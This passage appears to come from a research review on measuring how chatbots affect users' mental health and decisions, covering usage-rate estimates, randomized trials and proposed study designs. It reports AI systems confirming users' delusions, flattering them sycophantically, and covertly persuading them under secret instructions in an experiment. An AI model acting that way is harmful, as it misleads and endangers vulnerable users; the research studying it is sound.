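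The increase is also hard to interpret. Risky topics such as relationships and mental health made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but this can't explain the whole increase, because risk also rose within those topics. The researchers suggest that users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or that more vulnerable people began rating conversations. Better models may also have given programmers fewer reasons to complain, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

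Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp increase. Worse behavior by the new models could have contributed, but a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the increase continued over several months. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause. They could test whether the models contributed by giving the same user messages to the versions from before and after May.

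### Psychiatric patients in Denmark

Researchers at Aarhus University searched more than 10 million medical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The notes covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each match independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

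They concluded that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Another six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Five had eating disorders, and a chatbot might help such patients restrict calories. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to ease loneliness or learn about their condition.

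The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone whose notes the researchers searched, but this isn't the risk for patients who use chatbots, because the denominator includes people who never used one and some whose last appointment was before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Staff also did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI". Dividing by the 126 patients instead gives 30%, which is probably far too high, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

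Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in notes that mention possible harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributed part of the rise to growing awareness of chatbots among the staff who write the notes, in comments published by Healthcare in Europe. He called the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but the study can't establish whether they are. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot, and they didn't count actions or regrets.

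### ChatGPT users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some people may be in more than one group.

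Summaries of these estimates often merge them. For example, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, describe more than a million users, about 0.15%, with signs of severe distress, including both suicidal thoughts and delusions. They also note that the estimates depend on OpenAI's internal classifiers. If the same 0.15% applied to the more than 1 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share could have changed since then, because both the models and the users have changed.

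These figures describe users' mental states, which ChatGPT may have improved, worsened or left unchanged. Hundreds of thousands of users could show signs of psychosis or mania even if ChatGPT caused none of them. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times OpenAI's weekly figure. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe for people with these illnesses, since they may not mention their symptoms in a given week.

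### Why the rates can't be compared

By coincidence, three of the figures from these sources are almost identical.

| Source | Rate | Share of | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations | One week | Severe potential for reality distortion, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Active users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a user's messages |
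| The Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | Nearly three years | Notes suggesting that a chatbot may have harmed the patient's mental health |

None of the three figures shows that about 7 people in 10,000 are harmed. The first measures a chatbot's behaviour, the second users' symptoms, and the third what clinicians wrote down. They also have different denominators.

The measured rate depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. The rate per message is lower because even a user in crisis will send many messages that show no sign of it.

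Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user requires knowing how many conversations people have and whether the bad ones happen to the same people. Suppose that everyone has 200 conversations a year and that 0.018% of these contain a regretted action. On average, each user would have 200 × 0.00018 = 0.036 such conversations a year. If they were spread at random, the share of users with at least one in a year would be:

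1 − (1 − 0.00018)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 3.5%, or about 1 user in 28.

If each affected user instead had ten such conversations, the share of users affected would be 0.036 ÷ 10 = 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Many people may occasionally send a message they regret, or a small group may repeatedly act against its own judgement. The second pattern would be more worrying for the people in that group and perhaps easier for a company to detect.

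Weekly rates are just as hard to convert into yearly ones. If the same 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.07%. If they were different people every week, it would be about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%). The actual figure must be somewhere in between, because some episodes last for months and others pass within days.

To measure what share of users regret something they did after a conversation, a company would have to follow a random sample of users across all their conversations and ask them months later what they had done and how they felt about it.

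## Do people do what a chatbot advises, and are they better off?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial close to this kind of follow-up, though with paid volunteers. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of them reported whether they had followed its advice and how they were feeling.

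### Why the effect is 16 points and not 75%

Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed a problem in the chosen area with GPT-4o. These eight conditions covered every combination of whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice, and whether the model had access to the person's details and answers. In the ninth, participants talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

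In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people reported that they had followed the advice. That figure may include people whose behavior GPT-4o didn't change. Someone who had already decided to exercise more would count as following advice to exercise, and others may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, which suggests that there may be many such people.

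Because the researchers assigned people at random, the effect of being in an advice condition is the difference:

75.6% − 59.5% = 16.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

Even this difference doesn't measure the share of people who did something they wouldn't otherwise have done. It could be too low because the hobby group's chatbot also made suggestions, and some members may have acted only because of them. It could be too high because people usually have more reason to act on a health problem than on a hobby, and some would probably have acted after thinking about the problem on their own for 20 minutes.

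The effect of personalisation is easier to interpret, because everyone in that comparison discussed a problem. When GPT-4o had access to people's details and answers, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for specific advice made a clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalisation could have a larger effect in real products, which may store hundreds of conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who sought advice from a chatbot daily for five days, and found that personalised models changed people's attitudes and behaviour around asking for advice and sharing information.

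### Advice about serious problems

People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems. They were least likely to follow it when their problems were most serious, but 62% still did. Neither how easy the advice was to reverse nor how large its consequences were clearly affected whether people followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on a chatbot less when more is at stake, and that companies therefore need to build in safeguards instead of trusting users to be careful.

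The recommendation seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 16-point effect. The researchers could not randomly assign people to have serious problems. They also didn't ask the hobby group how serious its topics were, so there is no comparison figure to subtract from the 62%. Someone with a serious problem has a stronger reason to act, and if the advice was to see a doctor, following it was probably wise. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues.

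All of these figures are self-reported, and what people say can differ from what they do. In the Chinese hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, patients said they were reluctant to follow medical advice, but this reluctance didn't noticeably lead them to miss appointments or tests.

### Whether the advice helped

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better.

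Luettgau and colleagues also used short questionnaires about depression and anxiety to look for individuals who got worse. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of people in each condition had either crossed the threshold for possible illness or shown a clear rise in symptoms. That was more than 100 people, and without a comparison group, their decline could have been blamed on talking to a chatbot. The similar rates across conditions suggest that most of them would have got worse whatever they had talked about.

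But the trial could easily have missed a smaller difference, because only about 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up. If 7% of them deteriorated, the margin of error on the comparison would be more than three percentage points, so the trial might not have detected a true rate of 10% among people who got advice. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it also can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

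### The replies that the filter caught

Participants used a safer product than the public did, because a second language model checked every reply before it appeared. If it judged a reply harmful, GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers later read the replies the filter had flagged and concluded that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or 0.96% of the sample, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

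That is a low rate for a single conversation. If the risk were the same every time, someone who had one such conversation a week for a year would have a much higher chance of seeing a potentially harmful reply:

1 − (1 − 0.0096)<sup>52</sup> ≈ 39%.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers' estimate leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. They trained the filter on examples rated by clinicians, counsellors and career coaches, who often disagreed. It was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from harmful advice, but that test left out the borderline category, which might well include advice to leave a difficult partner.

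The trial provides little evidence about the cases that have reached the courts. Its participants had only one conversation each, whereas Bowen Wan sent more than 270,000 messages. They were also told to treat the advice with caution. The researchers chose a general sample and a single session partly for ethical reasons. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later updated several times.

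### A month of conversations

Longer trials come closer to ordinary use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They then measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

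None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues reported some small effects, which the revised version does not support. The lack of an effect wasn't because people ignored their instructions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper from the same trial, classed more than 40% of conversations in the personal-topic group as emotional support, far more than in the other two groups.

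People who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. The experiment can't show whether heavier use caused this, because the researchers set only a daily minimum of five minutes and participants chose how much longer to talk. Part of the link may come from people who were already doing worse using ChatGPT more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness. Tracking people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but something else, such as a slow separation from a partner, could still cause both.

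The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for little more than five minutes a day. Even if that much use is harmless, the 16 hours a day that Zane Shamblin described might not be.

### Chatbots that try to be friends

The AI Security Institute also tested whether a chatbot's personality matters over a month, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made five versions of one model by adding a set of numbers to its internal calculations to make it friendlier, or subtracting them to make it more distant. The friendliest versions told jokes, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political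 topics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier sessions.

People found the friendlier versions more engaging at first, but this advantage had shrunk by 62% by the twentieth session. They still became more attached to the friendlier versions, were sadder when conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately friendly chatbot had the strongest effects, and many of the chatbots released in 2025 were close to that level. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, which is some evidence that it doesn't greatly increase a chatbot's influence.

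A month of conversations with the chatbot had almost no effect on mental health. Friendlier chatbots made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the group that talked to it once.

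Emotional topics made people rely more on the chatbot, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale that included acting on its advice. The gap grew over the four weeks. If it kept growing, a user might become more willing to follow the advice without feeling any better for it.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals. They found that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early stages of dependency. Some people would fit this pattern by chance, since ratings go up and down from week to week, so the comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers express it as the number needed to harm, or how many people must receive the riskier version for one more of them to be affected:

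number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the riskier version − share affected with the other version).

Friendlier chatbots led to the pattern in about one additional person in 23, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Friendlier chatbots combined with emotional topics led to it in about one additional person in 11, or about 9 points. The pattern is a change in ratings, not an addiction, and nobody showed that it harmed these participants. But the trial does show how a chatbot can affect a minority of people while average mental health stays the same.

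### Compared with what?

The trials have conflicting results on whether talking to a chatbot is bad for people, partly because they compare it with different things. Luettgau, Fang and Kirk mainly compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, and compared them with people who carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and led them to eat dinner alone more often.

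This trial was much larger than the others, with 12,365 people. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the group with the daily conversations also spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that talking to an AI may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which would fit the accounts of relationships that ended. But people in this trial knew which group they were in, and thinking about their personal lives every day might have lowered their mood even if they had written in a diary instead. That explains less well why they ate dinner alone more often.

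Other comparisons had different results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students either texted another student, talked to a chatbot or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students.

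Whether people benefit from a chatbot also depends on its design. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a tool built to improve well-being increased students' positive emotions and sense of belonging. This may be because it encouraged them to act, for example by thanking someone in person. If so, chatbots can also benefit people by influencing what they do.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

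A chatbot that argues for something during ordinary use may have much less influence than one in a persuasion experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some people to a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

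| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The effect is small partly because 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. Assignment increased the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 effect of assignment by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who had such a conversation because they were assigned to it, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

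Some of the remaining gap may reflect timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues warn that this group may also differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern suggests that some of the influence fades.

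This is reassuring about a company secretly trying to change its users' politics, but less so about the cases of serious harm, in which the user usually raised the subject and then discussed it for weeks. Wan repeatedly asked about her medication, so ChatGPT never had to wait for a chance to bring it up. In that respect, her conversations were more like the open condition, and so were the conversations in the donation experiment and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on conflicts.

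People also noticed the covert persuasion. They were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A chatbot that agrees with its user may not raise the same suspicion, since participants in the conflict experiments often described the flattering version as objective. Velez and colleagues measured opinions, so even a 21-point shift doesn't show that anyone would have acted differently.

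### How an average can hide a disaster

Apart from immediate shifts in opinion, most average effects in these trials are modest, and many are too small to detect. But the averages would also be small if chatbots severely harmed a very small number of people.

Suppose that a month with a chatbot lowered the emotional health of one person in 1,000 by two standard deviations, enough to move an average person into the unhappiest 2% or 3%, and did nothing to anyone else. The average would fall by

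2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002 standard deviations.

The margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial was 0.05, 25 times as large as that change. If the chatbot also helped a few people by the same amount, even that change could be cancelled out.

Counting disasters directly doesn't work much better. Suppose that none of the 2,190 people who completed the advice trial came to serious harm because of their conversation. If the true risk were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)<sup>2,190</sup>. This falls below 5% only when p is more than about

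3 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 0.14%, or 1 in 730.

A trial with no disasters therefore couldn't rule out a risk as high as that level. If 1 in 730 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users came to serious harm, that would be about 1.4 million people, though nobody has evidence that the risk is anywhere near that high. Less serious outcomes would be hard to find too. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Claude, 2,302 conversations would contain an average of 0.4 regretted actions.

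The trials may also miss the people at greatest risk. Someone entering a manic episode is unlikely to complete 20 scheduled sessions, and 112 people in the advice trial didn't return for the follow-up. The dropout rate was similar in every condition, which helps keep the comparison between them fair, but some of the people who dropped out could have been in crisis. A risk of 1 in 100,000 in the general population might be 1 in 100 among people with a history of psychosis who talk to a chatbot all night, and none of these trials was designed to measure the risk in that group.

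Researchers could search their existing data for harm in smaller groups, such as people who were already depressed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but warn that poorly designed subgroup searches produce unreliable findings. If a chatbot affected nobody and researchers checked 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one group it seemed to harm. The dependency-like pattern that Kirk and colleagues found would be more convincing if a second trial using the same definition found it too.

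## How could better causal evidence be gathered ethically?

A trial that gave half its participants dangerous advice would be informative, but no ethics committee should allow it. Luettgau and colleagues write that even varying how much was at stake in their participants' problems would have been "ethically very challenging". Expecting harm can also rule out an experiment. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots and delusions are causally linked, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. A researcher who expects that result can't ethically ask vulnerable patients to talk to a flattering chatbot to see whether they fall ill.

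### Testing a safeguard instead of a harm

Researchers can run a trial that adds a safeguard instead of a risk, giving it to half the participants and leaving the other half with the product they already use. If fewer people in the safeguard group stop their medication, the difference shows how much harm the safeguard prevents.

Withholding a safeguard from half of users is fair to them only if there is real doubt about whether it helps. There is often such doubt; for example, if a chatbot refuses to discuss medication, people might ask a pharmacist or turn to a less careful chatbot. Once it is clear that the safeguard helps, everyone should get it.

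Such a trial compares the current chatbot with a more careful one, so it can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. To study that, researchers can pay people to stop using one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations and led people to meet others in person more often, but had no clear effect on their emotional state.

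The trial also had typical problems. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the one-day group had a smaller bonus to lose ($5.71 rather than $80). In the 14-day group, about a fifth of those who finished had used AI during the break. People who couldn't imagine two weeks without a chatbot probably didn't volunteer, though chatbots may affect them most.

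Researchers can also test a mild version of the suspected cause, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they assigned people to use a flattering chatbot for everyday dilemmas. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and how it ends a troubling conversation. But the precautions that make these trials acceptable also limit what researchers can learn from them. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) excluded people with suicidal or homicidal thoughts and people struggling to cope with severe mental illness, which protected them but means the results can't be applied to them.

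People at high risk can take part in research. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used an ordinary online panel to recruit people with recent mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts and emergency care, who had turned to chatbots for support. The study was a survey and didn't change anyone's chatbot. A trial of safeguards could also include such people, with extra supervision, because the riskiest option would be a product they already use.

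Without random assignment, a test of a safeguard is hard to interpret. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear while people use a chatbot by comparing participants' behaviour in different weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the changes could reflect different tasks or a growing awareness that the study was about risk. Showing the warnings to a random half of participants would have dealt with both problems.

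A trial should also test the product people use, because the same model can behave differently when reached through the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measured what it calls moral sycophancy in the same models through both the API and the ordinary user interface. For ChatGPT-5.3, the rate was 20% through the API and about 45% through the user interface. For one DeepSeek model, it was 82% through the API and 43% through the user interface.

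### A trial on stopping medication

Antidepressants would be reasonable drugs to start with. Many people stop taking them, and although stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, it is less likely to be fatal than stopping an epilepsy drug.

Pharmacies would invite 10,000 adults who have taken an antidepressant for at least six months and already use a particular chatbot. While they are well, participants would consent to researchers altering some of the chatbot's replies and reading their pharmacy and clinic records. They would also name an emergency contact. The company would keep the same model version running throughout the study, because Kirgis and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same.

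The chatbot would reply as usual until a participant wrote about stopping or cutting down a prescribed medicine. Software would then randomly assign the participant to one of two groups. In one, the chatbot would keep replying as usual. In the other, it would ask why the person wanted to stop and whether the prescriber knew, explain that stopping suddenly can be risky, and offer to draft a message to the doctor or pharmacist. Participants in both groups could call a pharmacist, and a filter would block plainly dangerous replies to either group.

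The trial can be much smaller if researchers assign participants to a chatbot only when they raise the subject. Suppose that a fifth of participants raise it, and that within six months 20% of them stop without medical supervision after the usual replies, compared with 15% after the careful ones. If researchers assigned everyone at the start, the 5-point effect would shrink to 1 point across the whole group, because most participants would never see a difference between the chatbots. Detecting a fall from, say, 10% to 9% would then take about 13,500 people per group. If researchers assigned only those who raise the subject, they would need about 900 per group. Of 10,000 recruits, 2,000 would raise it, which leaves a margin for dropouts.

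The main outcome would be an unsupervised stop, meaning that the pharmacy supplied no more tablets in the 30 days after the last ones should have run out and the clinic's notes show no agreement to stop. The people judging the records wouldn't know which replies each participant had received. They would also count agreed stops, severe side effects, relapses and hospital admissions, because a safeguard that keeps people on a drug that is harming them isn't a success. After six and twelve months, researchers would ask participants what they had done and whether they regretted it.

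The analysis would keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the chatbot's questions. If 200 of 1,000 people stopped unsupervised after the usual replies and 150 of 1,000 after the careful ones, the effect would be:

20% − 15% = 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 8.3.

This would be good evidence that the chatbot's usual replies lead some people to stop who wouldn't have stopped after more careful replies, but it wouldn't identify those people. The filter would probably make the estimate too low, since it would remove the worst replies from both groups. The result might also not apply to someone like Bowen Wan, who took a different kind of drug and used her chatbot far more than most people do.

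### When companies change their chatbots

Companies often change a chatbot for everyone at once, or in some countries before others. If users don't control the timing, researchers can compare people with and without the change almost as if someone had assigned them at random.

ChatGPT's memory is a good example. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, but at first only for paying users outside Britain, the EU and a few other European countries. Researchers could compare how much an outcome changed in the United States with how much it changed in Britain. Suppose that unsupervised stops per 10,000 paying users rose from 20 to 26 in the United States and from 18 to 21 in Britain. The estimated effect of memory would be:

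(26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 per 10,000.

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that without memory the American rate would have risen by 3, as the British rate did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method to study an AI writing tool. Australia was the comparison for the United States, Britain and Canada because earlier trends in the four countries had been similar. The tool changed the petitions people wrote but not how well the petitions did. Researchers studying chatbots should check both what the chatbot wrote and what happened to users.

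An update to GPT-4o complicates the memory comparison. On 25 April 2025, about two weeks after memory arrived, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more flattering, and it began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Both countries got the update, so its effect would cancel out if it were the same in both. But flattery may do more damage when the chatbot also remembers a user's grievances, and then the estimate would mix the effects of memory and flattery.

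The update lasted only a few days, which is too short to study most breakdowns or divorces but might be long enough to study messages that people regret within hours. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, 100 million conversations a day would contain about 18,000 regretted actions. Chance would usually change that number by no more than about 260, so a 10% rise would be easy to detect. Only OpenAI has the logs needed for this study. Researchers would need to compare the days of the update with the same days in other weeks, because they included a weekend, when people may send more personal messages.

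Other events offer different comparisons:

| Event | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, August 2025 | The same users before and after | OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | People who still used it and similar users of newer models | Those who had stayed with it were often unusually attached to it |
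| Outages | Hours with and without the service | Most are too short to affect a treatment or a marriage |
| Italy's temporary ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Italy and similar countries | Some Italians got round the ban |
| Character.AI's limit on under-18s, late 2025 | Users just under and just over 18 | Teenagers can lie about their age, and turning 18 changes other things too |

Taking a chatbot away can also cause distress. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and found its successors cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites earlier research on Replika, whose users grieved when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. If users' mental health worsened in the weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, that wouldn't show GPT-4o had been good for them. Researchers would need to follow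 them for months to find out.

People who evade a ban make its effect look smaller. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italy's ChatGPT ban immediately reduced software developers' productivity by 8.7%, and noted that some developers may have kept using ChatGPT through VPNs. If a fifth did so and lost nothing, the average loss among the rest would have been 8.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 11%.

A rise in recorded cases after a chatbot model's release isn't enough to make the release a natural experiment. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 American patients and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Clinicians had recorded 24 of the 28 interactions after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period covered about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would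 have put about 16 of them there. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had heard more about the problem. Either change could explain the excess, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by comparing users' behaviour just before and just after each new version of a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) did this with heavy users of WildChat, a public chatbot service, to see whether GPT updates narrowed the range of ideas in their conversations. It accounted for a months-long GPT-4 outage on the service. All six versions of the analysis pointed to a narrowing, but only two were statistically significant.

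### Comparing people with their earlier selves

After a crisis, researchers can compare a person's chatbot use just beforehand with their use in earlier weeks, a method called a case-crossover study. In 1997 Redelmeier and Tibshirani used it to study 699 drivers with mobile phones who had been in collisions. They compared phone records from just before each crash with records from earlier periods, and estimated that using a phone roughly quadrupled the risk of a collision. No chatbot study appears to have used this method yet, though chat logs record the time of every message just as phone bills record the time of every call.

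Because each person is compared with themselves, fixed characteristics such as a family history of psychosis can't explain the result. Only people whose exposure differed between the two periods contribute to it. Suppose researchers study 200 people who abruptly stopped their medication. For 60 of them, the chatbot endorsed stopping in the final week but not in an earlier comparison week. For 20, it endorsed stopping only in the earlier week. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of stopping with and without the endorsement, would be 60 ÷ 20 = 3.

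The method doesn't account for things that change over time, such as an emerging illness. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose behaviour had been escalating for a week before he reached hospital. Anything unusual about his chatbot use that week could have resulted from his mania. Researchers could instead examine the weeks before the first sign of illness, which they might date from sleep data or messages to relatives. They could also study a change the person didn't choose, such as a new model version that arrived in the weeks before some people's crises but not others'.

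### Comparing people who were harmed with people who weren't

A case-control study starts with people who have had the outcome, finds similar people who haven't, and looks back at what each group was exposed to. The Stanford logs could supply only the first group. Suppose that researchers collect logs from 200 people who stopped a drug unsupervised and 200 who kept taking it. If the chatbot had reassured 80 of the first group and 50 of the second about stopping, the odds ratio would be:

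(80 × 150) ÷ (120 × 50) = 2.

The result of comparing harmed and unharmed users depends heavily on how they are recruited. If the harmed users answer an advertisement about dangerous chatbots and the others come from a paid online panel, the first group will contain many people who already blame the chatbot. It would be better to recruit both groups from the same pharmacies, with an invitation that doesn't mention harm. Researchers should match people by drug, chatbot model and month, but probably not by conversation length. If flattery does harm by keeping people talking, matching on length would hide some of that harm.

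Bergson and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using clinical notes. Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of 17 patients whose use seemed neutral. This could mean that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, or that clinicians look harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. The researchers had no chat logs to help them tell these explanations apart.

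### Linking logs to records and asking people later

All of these designs would work better with records of what people did. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. If customers agreed, researchers could also link transcripts to bank records to study financial losses. The linked data could show whether someone moved their savings before or after the chatbot recommended it. Researchers would still need a suitable comparison group, because the timeline alone wouldn't show what the person would have done without that recommendation.

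Some people will refuse to share their data. In the follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' trial, 326 of 442 participants shared data on how much they had used ChatGPT. Fewer would probably have shared what they wrote, and those with the most painful conversations might be the least willing.

Companies can already analyse conversations on a scale that outsiders can't. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A similar project could ask a random sample of users about a decision soon after they discussed it, ask a month later what they did, and ask after six months whether they regretted it.

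Luettgau and colleagues paid participants more per hour for the follow-up than for the first session, and lost very few of them. They asked whether following the advice had made people feel better, but didn't ask about regret. People in hospital or in crisis are unlikely to answer a survey, which is another reason to link survey answers to records. Adding questions about regret to a randomised trial of a safeguard would show how many regretted actions the safeguard prevented.

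### How many people a study needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of people with the outcome in each group. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For an outcome that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000:

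n = 7.84 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 people per group.

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
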